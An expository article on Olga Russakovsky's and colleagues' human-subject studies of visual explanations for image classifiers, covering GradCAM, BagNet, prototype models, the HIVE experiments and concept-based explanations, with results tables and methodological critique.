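# Olga Russakovsky's work on testing explanations of vision models with people

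## Visual explanations and the case for testing them on people

Olga Russakovsky is an associate professor of computer science at Princeton University and works on computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images. Her homepage, *Olga Russakovsky*, also lists her as associate director of the Princeton AI Lab. As a doctoral student at Stanford, she was on the team that developed ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs (Princeton Engineering, *Diversifying AI through data collection and career development*, 2024). Since 2021 she and her co-authors have tested whether explanations of image-recognition models help the people who read them. Sunnie S. Y. Kim and Vikram V. Ramaswamy led most of the papers.

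An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. It computes a score for each category, converts the scores to probabilities and outputs the most probable category. Research on explaining these models often uses two sets of photographs, CUB and ImageNet. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, so a classifier for it computes 200 probabilities and outputs a species name, such as "red-bellied woodpecker". ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from animals to household objects.

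An image classifier gives no reasons for its output, and the probability it reports can mislead. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, collected 50 ImageNet photographs that a standard classifier had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. People who rely on a classifier therefore want help catching its errors and deciding how far to trust a given prediction. They also want to check that a correct prediction was made for acceptable reasons. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, use the well-known case of a model that told wolves from huskies by whether the background was snow or grass. Such a model does well when wolves appear on snow but mislabels a wolf on grass.

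### How the explanations work

A visual explanation is a display meant to show why an image classifier gave a particular output. For example, it might show why a classifier correctly identified the species in a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker on a tree trunk.

The most familiar explanation would be a heatmap, which colours the image regions that counted most for the prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised a version, GradCAM, that recurs in every study below. It works on convolutional networks, long the usual kind of image classifier. Near its end such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe, and each grid records where in the photograph some pattern occurs. GradCAM computes how strongly the woodpecker score would respond to a small change in each cell, then averages the responses over a grid to give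 that grid a single weight, α. It adds up the grids A in proportion to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

GradCAM's heatmap, laid over the photograph, might be red on the bird's head and blue on the tree trunk. A viewer can then tell that the head mattered, but not whether its colour, beak or outline did. GradCAM is a post hoc method, meaning it runs on an already trained classifier without requiring changes to it.

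BagNet also produces heatmaps, but it is interpretable by design, meaning that its own steps can serve as the explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), the first of the Princeton papers on human testing, describes how it works. BagNet gathers evidence from small regions of the photograph and fills in one map for each species. It then sums each map and outputs the species with the largest total. The woodpecker map is therefore part of the calculation, and a viewer with all 200 maps could in principle find the prediction by looking for the reddest one.

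Neither kind of heatmap shows what a region resembles. ProtoPNet, the model introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), does. During training it learns ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all for CUB. Each prototype is a patch of a training image, such as the head of a particular woodpecker. For a new photograph, the model measures the distance d between a prototype and every region, using the network's internal coding of the images instead of raw pixels. It keeps the closest region and converts its distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), which is higher for smaller distances. The small constant ε keeps the score finite. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of the species and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. The model computes a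 weighted sum of such scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. On cropped bird photographs, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of comparable networks without prototypes.

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each fork holds one prototype, and the model takes one branch if any region of the photograph resembles it closely enough and the other if none does, until it reaches a species. For the woodpecker, the path might run through a red crown (present), a barred back (present) and a webbed foot (absent). In Nauta and colleagues' own example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. After pruning, a tree for CUB has roughly 200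 prototypes and makes about eight decisions per photograph, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000 comparisons. The tree uses absence as evidence, whereas ProtoPNet's training pushes the weights on other species' prototypes towards zero to discourage reasoning of the form "it is this bird because it is not that one".

A concept-based explanation describes the prediction in words, as a list of named concepts with weights. For the woodpecker, it might read "red crown +2.1, barred back +1.3, water −0.8" (invented figures). The weights come from a probe dataset, a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts.

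### Examples and automatic scores

Chen and colleagues, who invented ProtoPNet, wrote that it reasons in a way "qualitatively similar" to how ornithologists and physicians explain hard cases. Nauta and colleagues likened the decisions of their model, ProtoTree, to human reasoning. Yet researchers usually assessed interpretable-by-design models by their accuracy and argued for their interpretability with a few examples, according to Kim and colleagues, who describe their studies of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree as the first with human participants.

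Explainable AI research beyond bird models also rarely tested explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they identified only 128, or 0.7%, as having tested an explanation on people. That figure is too low, because the search relied on phrases in titles and abstracts such as "human evaluation" and "user experiment" but did not include "user study" or "human study", the usual names for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues point out that a tenfold undercount would still leave the share at 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five papers evaluated its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is probably the fairer estimate for the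 better venues.

Researchers could also score heatmaps automatically, without asking users. The pointing game is a typical test. Annotators first draw a box around the object in each test image. A computer then finds the hottest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if the point lies inside the box and a miss otherwise. A heatmap method's score is its proportion of hits. Selvaraju and colleagues used a modified version of the pointing game to assess GradCAM.

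On the woodpecker photograph, a heatmap scores a hit if it peaks on the bird and a miss if it peaks on the trunk. But the classifier may have recognised the species by the trunk, in which case the accurate heatmap scores a miss and the inaccurate one a hit. *AttributionLab* (2023) likewise objects that a network may use features other than the ones people find salient, and that an observer who accepts a heatmap because it highlights the object is showing confirmation bias.

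Other scores, such as the deletion score, don't use the box. To compute the deletion score, researchers remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and take a steep fall in the classifier's confidence as a sign that the heatmap was right. Colin and colleagues note that the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and that a heatmap method has an advantage if it uses the same replacement in its own calculations.

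Such scores are only indirect measures because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare them with. Anyone with the model can inspect its arithmetic, but that involves millions of operations and doesn't readily show which image regions mattered, which is what the heatmap is supposed to reveal. Researchers can get around this by building a synthetic dataset in which they set the reason themselves, but their findings are then about that dataset. The scores also fit only heatmaps. They can't be used on a path through a decision tree, for example, because it has no hottest point.

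### The argument for human studies

Kim and colleagues start from the premise that an explanation can be interpretable to one person and not to another. A display that satisfies its designers may overwhelm a birdwatcher. A single ProtoPNet explanation consists of ten prototypes with their source images, ten heatmaps, and a column of scores and weights. Whether someone can use all of that depends as much on the person as on the model, so explanations have to be tested with people.

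They also ask for claims that can turn out false. A task with right and wrong answers can refute a claim, unlike an example chosen because it looks convincing. If people who see the explanations do no better than chance, the explanations do not help those people with that task. For this reason Kim and colleagues are wary of studies that rest on participants' own ratings. Involving people does not guarantee a good test. Suh and colleagues found that many of the human evaluations in their set amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or to comparing a new method with an obviously worse one.

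A shared task also allows different kinds of explanation to be compared on one scale. A pointing-game score cannot be sensibly compared with a path through a tree, but researchers can show a person either kind of explanation and test whether that person can tell a right prediction from a wrong one, which is the core of HIVE.

How much weight human studies should carry is less settled. In the abstract of their 2021 preprint, Kim and colleagues argued that human studies "should be the gold standard" for judging how interpretable a method is to users. The later version's abstract omits the phrase, and the paper presents HIVE as a complement to algorithmic evaluation. This milder position is easier to defend, because a human study measures whether an explanation helps someone do something, not whether it is faithful to what the model did. Colin and colleagues warn that people may agree with a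 simplified explanation even when it gives them a wrong idea of the model.

The usual objection to these studies is their cost. Kim and colleagues reply that one of their GradCAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at a wage of $12 an hour. That is consistent with the average length of their GradCAM studies, 6.9 minutes, which comes to about $69 in wages. ProtoPNet took participants about twice as long and would cost about twice as much. Colin and colleagues put their cost at $50 per method and scenario. Kim and colleagues think the real obstacles are the time, effort and expertise needed to design a study and its interface, and they released their code to spare others some of that work.

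This answers the objection for lay participants, but many explanations are intended for experts such as ornithologists and radiologists, who do not work for $12 an hour. Suh and colleagues noticed that many studies used college students instead and that some had only two or three experts. HIVE has the same gap, and it acknowledges that an ideal evaluation would use a real application with experts or actual users.

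### Earlier and concurrent studies with people

In early human studies of visual explanations, researchers mostly asked participants which explanation seemed more reasonable or which model seemed more trustworthy. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, reported that GradCAM-based displays helped untrained people pick out the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions. Between 2020 and 2021, three groups gave participants harder tasks and got less encouraging results.

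Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and asked them to pick, from five options, the wrong label a classifier had given it. Some workers also saw heatmaps from three methods. Across two experiments with 150 workers, heatmaps lowered accuracy, from 81% to 73% in the first and from 73% to 63% in the second, which kept the two groups of workers strictly apart. Accuracy fell most for errors that arose from similar-looking objects or from the background. Workers saw all the heatmaps on one page, so the results can't show whether any single method was responsible. The four decoy labels came at random from the rest of ImageNet's categories, so workers could often rule them out by common sense.

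Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked them to judge whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted category. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a simple rule that accepted every prediction above a confidence threshold reached 80.8% accuracy, participants with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and participants with a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. On a set of 120 dog breeds, which most laypeople cannot tell apart, participants with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

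As a control, the study included a heatmap from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. On a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier, people with this heatmap judged 72.1% of labels correctly, and people with GradCAM 72.6%, a difference well within chance. GradCAM therefore does not seem to have given people information about the model. People shown the three similar images did better, at 76.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also compared pointing-game results with human accuracy. The correlation was 0.21 at best and close to zero in most cases, so a good score on the automatic test was a poor guide to usefulness. In a small follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with similar images than with GradCAM.

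Colin and colleagues, working at the same time as the Princeton group, tested how well people understood a model by asking them to predict its outputs. Participants studied examples of the outputs, with or without heatmaps, then predicted the model's outputs for new photographs without seeing any heatmaps. Merely liking the explanations would not improve their predictions. In experiments with 1,150 people, heatmaps helped in two of three scenarios. With the model that sorted wolves from huskies by background, people who had trained with GradCAM predicted 84.1% of outputs correctly by the last session, against 62.9% for people who had trained without heatmaps. The gains were smaller with two families of leaves, and different methods worked best. No heatmap helped with two species of fox that the model often confused.

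Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. People easily notice snow behind a wolf once a heatmap highlights it, but highlighting an ear doesn't help much if they don't know how the two foxes' ears differ. Consistent with this explanation, the highlighted regions looked more alike in the fox scenario than in the other two, but three scenarios are too few to establish a general rule.

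None of the three groups tested a prototype model or BagNet on people, and each used a different task. Nobody yet knew whether ProtoPNet's ten patches help people more than GradCAM's single coloured image.

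## HIVE: can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Kim and colleagues built HIVE, short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, to test heatmaps and prototypes on the same tasks. They ran 19 studies, each covering one explanation method and one task, with 50 people per study recruited on Mechanical Turk, 950 in all. Most participants knew little about machine learning. On average they placed themselves between "have heard about" it and "know the basics".

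### The tasks

In the agreement task, a participant sees a photograph, one prediction and its explanation, then rates the prediction on a four-point scale from "fairly confident that prediction is incorrect" to "fairly confident that prediction is correct". The top two ratings count as accepting the prediction. Random answers would be right half the time.

In the distinction task, participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each for a different category, and picked the category that seemed correct. Random answers would be right a quarter of the time. In the GradCAM and BagNet studies, participants also did an output prediction task, where they had to say which of the four categories the model had chosen.

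Kim and colleagues wanted people to rely on the explanations and not on what they already knew, so they replaced the names of the predicted categories with numbers. Otherwise, people could judge a prediction of "tripod" just by checking whether the photograph showed one. The study used birds for the same reason, since few laypeople can tell 200 species apart. But hiding the names also keeps people from using knowledge that might help a real user catch an error. For example, a birdwatcher could reject the label "scarlet tanager" on a photograph of a sparrow without seeing a heatmap.

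They also had to simplify the prototype models. According to the *Supplementary material for "HIVE"*, they removed the heatmaps, similarity scores and weights from ProtoPNet's display and put the prototypes in random order, so that participants saw only pairs of image patches to compare. Pilot testers found ProtoTree's full tree, with 511 forks, overwhelming. So in the distinction task, the model made all but the last two decisions, and participants made those two to arrive at one of four species.

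Each group of 50 consisted of ten sets of five people, and each set saw different photographs. So a study that showed each person ten photographs covered about 100, but only five people judged each one.

### Results of the agreement task

Every participant in the agreement task saw ten predictions, five right and five wrong, in random order. With GradCAM on CUB, participants accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore about 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

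The table gives the acceptance rates in all six of the main agreement studies, with the accuracy of each model on ordinary test photographs.

| Explanation and images | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, CUB | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 81.0% |
| BagNet, CUB | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 74.2% |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 79.9% |
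| ProtoTree, CUB | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 81.7% |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 | 76.1% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 | 66.7% |

Averaged over the six studies, people accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions better measures how much an explanation helped, because someone who accepts everything scores 100% on right predictions without having learned anything. By that measure, ProtoPNet and BagNet helped somewhat on birds, while GradCAM and ProtoTree hardly did. Scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 21 to 36 percentage points, so with 50 people per study, a gap of less than about ten points between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

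ProtoPNet's apparent lead over GradCAM may come from the training photographs in its display, which show participants what the predicted species looks like, rather than from the prototypes themselves. Kim and colleagues also ran a version of the GradCAM and BagNet studies with three example photographs from the predicted category. On CUB, people with GradCAM and examples accepted 83.2% of right predictions and 63.2% of wrong ones. That 20-point difference matches ProtoPNet's, and with BagNet and examples the difference was 28 points. A few ordinary photographs of the species may therefore have helped as much as ten matched patches, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

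### Confirmation bias or a sensible default

Kim and colleagues say people often accepted wrong predictions because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. They write that explanations "engender human trust, even for incorrect predictions".

A less troubling explanation also fits the figures. Participants may have assumed that a working classifier is usually right, which would be a good reason to accept a prediction unless something looked wrong with it. The models in these studies were usually right, but Kim and colleagues designed the task so that half of the predictions were wrong. In all six studies, participants accepted a smaller share of predictions than the model's real accuracy would have justified. With GradCAM on CUB, they accepted about 70% of predictions from a model that is right 81% of the time. On an ordinary sample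 of bird photographs, a person with the GradCAM group's acceptance rates would be right only about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for a person who accepted everything.

Participants had little information about how often the model would be right. In the ProtoPNet study, the agreement screen did not state the model's accuracy. Participants learned about the 79.9% accuracy and the even split between right and wrong predictions only after they had finished. Before the task, they had seen one right and one wrong prediction as examples, which could have led some of them to expect many errors.

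A control group that saw the photograph and the words "Species 2" with no explanation could help distinguish between the two accounts. If this group also accepted about 70% of predictions, the explanations would not be the source of the trust, but if it accepted far fewer, they probably would be. Kim and colleagues left out such a group, reasoning that its display would contain no relevant information with the category names hidden. They compared their results with chance instead.

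That reasoning works for accuracy, because people with no information cannot reliably beat 50% on an even mixture of right and wrong predictions. It does not work for acceptance, because people with no information could accept anywhere from 0% to 100% of predictions, and confirmation bias is a claim about acceptance. This objection is an inference from HIVE's design and figures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE on other grounds.

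The objection weakens the claim that explanations create misplaced trust, but not the finding that they did little to correct it. People who saw an explanation still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

### Results of the distinction task

Kim and colleagues treat the distinction task as their main test, because a participant who must choose among four explanations cannot agree with each one. The four explanations were for the model's four highest-scoring categories if it had classified the photograph correctly, and for its three highest-scoring categories and the true one if it had not. For the two prototype models, the task used only photographs the model had classified correctly.

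| Explanation and images | Correct category found, model right | Correct category found, model wrong | Model's output found, model right | Model's output found, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, CUB | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, CUB | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 33.8% | – | – | – |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
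| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

GradCAM's 71.2% on birds is the best result in HIVE, but it does not show that people could recognise a correct prediction. When the model is right, its output is the correct category, so a participant who can identify one can identify the other. The four heatmaps shared one colour scale, which kept differences in strength visible, and participants may have used those differences to choose.

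When the model was wrong, participants shown GradCAM heatmaps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice the chance rate, but identified the true species only 26.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The heatmaps therefore gave them some idea of what the model had predicted but no usable sign that the prediction was wrong.

Participants often could not predict BagNet's output, even though they only had to find the reddest of four maps taken directly from the model's calculation. On birds, they chose correctly half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's maps for its top few categories look too much alike.

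Participants generally did worse on ImageNet, which has familiar objects, than on birds. One possible reason is that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so participants may not know which one the label refers to. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated these studies while showing participants each photograph's true label. Accuracy fell slightly in most conditions. They suggest that the label led people to favour heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, which is a poor guide to what the model predicted.

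Even an accurate heatmap can fail to reveal a wrong prediction. If a classifier confuses two similar sparrows because of their heads, the heatmap will highlight the head, and nothing about it will look wrong. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues left heatmaps out of the agreement task for a related reason: heatmaps are meant to reflect what the model did, which can conflict with matching people's intuitions. They later added heatmaps to the task.

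### Comparison with automatic scores

Kim and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores would have predicted these results. They scored the GradCAM heatmaps with the pointing game and two related measures of how well a heatmap covers the labelled object. In the agreement task, the scores barely correlated with participants' confidence in the predictions. In the distinction task, the scores had no meaningful relation to the categories participants chose.

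A possible reason is that GradCAM tends to highlight the bird whatever species the heatmap is for, and most bird photographs show a single bird near the centre. On CUB photographs that the model classified correctly, the heatmap for the predicted species hit the bird 92% of the time, and the heatmap for the runner-up, a wrong species, hit it 74% of the time. When the model was wrong, the heatmap for its mistaken choice scored 83%, compared with 73% for the true species. On ImageNet, the heatmaps for the right category and the runner-up scored 95% and 93%.

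This makes the lack of correlation less surprising. If all four heatmaps cover the bird about equally well, their scores differ too little to predict people's choices. The correlation might be stronger for heatmaps of more varied quality. But a score that is nearly as high for wrong categories as for right ones is of little use for catching errors.

### Prototypes and human judgments of similarity

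People can follow a prototype explanation only if the patches that the model scores as similar also look similar to them. In the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree studies, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate each pair of patches from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar) and compared the ratings with the models' similarity scores.

For ProtoTree, the model's scores and people's ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.06). The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker. Its scores can't be compared between photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings, with agreement corresponding to a negative correlation. They found −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Neither was statistically significant, which they took as a sign of a gap between the model and people. But the p-values they report, 0.49 and 0.12, match a comparison of only ten points, the number of prototypes per species. With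 so few points, even a moderate correlation such as −0.52 can't reach significance, so people and ProtoPNet may agree more than the paper suggests.

The participants did seem to understand how the models reason. They rated the prototypes of species they accepted or chose as more similar than those of species they rejected (2.9 against about 2 for ProtoPNet). Before the ProtoTree task, they practised on a simple decision tree for sorting fruit and answered 86.5% of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that ProtoTree's poor results were not due to participants misunderstanding decision trees. In another version of the agreement task, which made more use of the tree, participants marked the first decision they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, not reliably better than chance. The difficulty is more likely in the individual steps, where participants have to see why the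 model considers a certain patch of feathers present or absent.

### A test with the scores left in

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE did not show people how prototype models decide, because it hid the similarity scores and split the prototypes by species. They also consider four-point ratings unreliable, because people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar". And they point out that the rectangles ProtoPNet uses to mark a patch can cover much more than the region the model responded to.

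Davoodi and colleagues designed their own tests, also on Mechanical Turk, for six prototype models and images of birds (CUB), cars, and cats, dogs and similar animals from ImageNet. To test similarity, they outlined the matching regions more tightly and showed participants two matches at a time. Participants could choose the match whose regions were closer in concept, or answer "both" or "none". They accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches, and the highest rate for any model was 43%, for TesNet. Davoodi and colleagues note that this leads to much the same conclusion as HIVE's ratings, though the method was different.

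HIVE's test of the decision process had a very different result. Participants saw the ten prototypes that had responded most strongly to a photograph, each with its category number and a confidence value, scaled so that the strongest prototype had 100%. They had to guess the model's output from this information, and for ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time.

The two results are compatible because people can do the second task without judging likeness. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 12, with confidence values above 80%, and the other three carry different numbers, a participant can answer 12 without looking at the bird. The instructions even explained that the model goes by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, which is reasonable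 for testing whether people can follow the procedure but makes the test easier. Still, people were right only 49% of the time with ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several categories.

Participants can add up the scores to work out what the model chose, but not whether it chose correctly, because the sum favours the model's output either way. Someone could predict every output and still accept every error. To catch an error, a participant has to notice that a match with a high score is a bad one, and people and models judge matches differently.

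The criticism of HIVE's display is still fair. Its 54.5% for ProtoPNet in the distinction task measures how well people do with the patches alone, so it isn't evidence that they cannot follow the full explanation. Kim and colleagues left out the totals because they wanted to know what people themselves find similar. With the totals on the screen, participants would only have had to pick the largest number.

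### Newer explanations

Researchers have since proposed many other visual explanations, but few have tested whether these help people catch errors. One exception is *EPIC* (2025), which introduced a way to explain already trained classifiers with prototypes. It repeated HIVE's agreement test and compared the results with HIVE's. People who saw the new explanations recognised 44.7% of wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4% on CUB. In HIVE, people recognised 44.8% and 32.8% with GradCAM, and 46.4% on CUB with ProtoPNet. These results show no sign of progress, though the two studies tested different groups of people.

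*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaced the heatmap with a line drawing of the features that mattered. In the main test, 176 people saw a heatmap, a drawing or a photograph of a face for a fraction of a second and then named its expression. They recognised the model's predicted expression far more often from the drawings than from the heatmaps. However, the heatmaps appeared without the photograph, and a heatmap is hard to interpret without the face behind it.

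Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people could find the model's errors. Their method may make those errors more convincing, because the program adjusts the strokes until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the predicted label. If the model mistakes a surprised face for a happy one, the program will make the drawing look happier.

Explanations by example have done better. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of choosing similar images to show alongside a prediction, with 100 participants in two groups. People who saw images chosen by the new method rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.49 on average, against 2.83 for people who saw nearest neighbours chosen in the standard way. Ratings of right predictions were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the new method did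 not make people more sceptical of predictions in general.

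## Concept-based explanations: the dataset, the concepts and the reader

HIVE did not include concept-based explanations, which users preferred in later interviews. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied them separately, mainly on a model that recognises scenes, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They asked how much an explanation depends on the photographs used to make it, whether the model is likely to use the concepts named in the explanation, and how many concepts a reader can handle.

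### Making a concept-based explanation

The scene model sorts photographs into 365 categories, such as bedroom, kitchen and hockey arena. It learned them from Places365, a large collection of photographs labelled by scene. To explain its predictions in terms of objects, researchers need a probe dataset with labelled objects.

In the simplest method, researchers run the model on the probe dataset and record its predictions. For each scene, they then fit a weighted sum of the concept labels to those predictions:

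score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is 1 if the concept is in the photograph and 0 if it is not, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure finds weights w that reproduce the model's predictions as closely as possible, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. The explanation is the list of remaining weights, which the penalty keeps short.

For "bedroom", Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation with 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3), sofa (−1.3) and windowpane (+0.8). Ignoring the constant, a photograph with a bed, a sofa and a windowpane scores 4.2 − 1.3 + 0.8 = 3.7. A reader who overlooks the sofa gets 5.0, and one who overlooks the bed gets −0.5. The explanation predicts "bedroom" if the bedroom score is higher than the scores for the other scenes.

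The weight for sky, like the others, reflects a correlation. The model may respond to sky seen through a window, or rooms with a view may tend to be bedrooms in this dataset. The method can't distinguish between these possibilities because it uses only people's labels and the model's final predictions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied four published methods:

- NetDissect names individual neurons, by comparing the regions where a neuron responds with the regions where people have outlined each concept.
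- TCAV finds a direction in the model's internal coding that separates images with a concept from images without it, then measures how sensitive the prediction is to that direction.
- IBD also finds a direction for each concept, and splits a prediction into a weighted sum of these directions plus a remainder.
- Concept Bottleneck is an interpretable-by-design model that first computes a score for each labelled concept and then predicts the category from those scores.

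### One model, two probe datasets

Most researchers in this area use Broden, a collection of four datasets with labels for 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues took two of its parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), and used each to explain the same scene model.

The explanations differed widely. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. The explanation for "cornfield" included a dog with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

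Each explanation may still accurately describe what the model does on the photographs used to produce it, but it would be a mistake to present either as a general account of how the model recognises a cornfield. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation is usable only for images like those in its probe dataset.

To estimate how much of the model's behaviour each dataset could capture at best, they also retrained the model's last layer to imitate its original predictions on the probe images, using the model's full internal representation instead of a list of concepts. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the original predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. Pascal has about half as many images, which may explain some of the difference. For a Concept Bottleneck bird classifier, whose probe images resemble its training images, the figure was 89.3%.

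NetDissect's results were similarly unstable. It named 123 neurons with each dataset, and Ramaswamy and colleagues write that 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Their appendix lists 69 such neurons, and their conference slides give 56%, which matches 69 of 123. The count depends partly on judgment, since it includes neurons named "car" with one dataset and "bus" with the other.

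Both names could be right if a neuron responds to two things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found only seven such neurons among the 69. They probably missed some, because ADE20k's label for a bus is "autobus". All nine neurons in the list of mismatches that were named "bus" using Pascal score exactly zero for "bus" in ADE20k, as they would if ADE20k had no such label.

For TCAV, they used cosine similarity to compare the directions that the two datasets gave for 32 common concepts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The 32 values listed in the appendix have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078. The figure gives the average as 0.087, but the text gives it as 0.078, so the text seems to report the median.

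Either number is very low, but the dataset may not be the only cause. The model's internal representation has 512 dimensions, and in a space that large, very different directions can separate the same images. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to split ADE20k in half and compare the directions from the two halves. If those were also nearly unrelated, the method itself would be unstable.

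*UFO*, the next paper by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), gives some reason to doubt the method. They kept the model and the probe dataset fixed and varied what the explanation had to reproduce. The top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match the model's scores for all the scenes, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it only had to match the predicted scene. Across six versions of the explanation, any two typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts for a scene.

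### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scene

Explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the model first recognises the bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is unlikely if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They therefore trained a separate classifier for each concept and compared its performance with the scene model's.

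Their measure was normalized average precision. A classifier for beds gives every photograph a score, and the photographs are ranked by it. Precision at some point in the ranking is the share of photographs above that point that really contain a bed, and average precision is the mean over the ranking. It is 100% if all the photographs with beds come first. Rare concepts get lower values even from equally good classifiers, so the normalized version treats all concepts as equally common:

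precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p))

Here R is the share of photographs with the concept that rank above the chosen point, F is the share of photographs without the concept that rank above it, and p is the assumed frequency of the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues set p to 1/365 for scenes and 1/200 for birds, which is how often each category would appear if all were equally common.

The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene categories. For CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for bird species. IBD's explanations of ten scenes had the same problem. Of the 50 concepts that mattered most in them, five per scene, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they explained. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

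The low assumed frequency makes these percentages look worse than they are. A classifier that finds 80% of beds and wrongly flags 1% of other photographs would have a precision of only 18% at p = 1/365. A random ranking would score about 0.3%. In the TCAV experiment, the ADE20k classifiers for common concepts ranked a photograph with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on average.

The comparison also favours the scenes. All layers of the scene model were trained on about 1.8 million photographs. The concept classifiers were linear classifiers on top of a network trained on ImageNet. They were trained on about 11,800 photographs, and some concepts appeared in little more than ten of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried a network trained on Places365 instead and found no significant difference, so the choice of network probably doesn't explain the result, but the shortage of examples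 could. A fairer test would train scene classifiers in the same way, on equally few examples.

Even if the concepts are harder to learn, a model can use a concept it detects only some of the time. Suppose it detects the toilet, the bathtub and the shower each in 60% of bathrooms, independently. It will then detect at least one of them in 94% of bathrooms. "Bathroom" would be easier to learn than any of the three concepts, even though the model would rely on them.

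Concept Bottleneck is a real example of this. It computes the species from its concept scores, so it relies on them however learnable the concepts are. Yet the median for its species is 65.9%, while separate classifiers for the same concepts reach 2.3%. The model may detect the concepts better than those classifiers do, or partial detection may be enough. It may also store other information in the scores, a possibility that Ramaswamy and colleagues raise in *UFO*. In that case, a score labelled "black wing" would represent more than a black wing, and their suspicion of the explanation would be justified.

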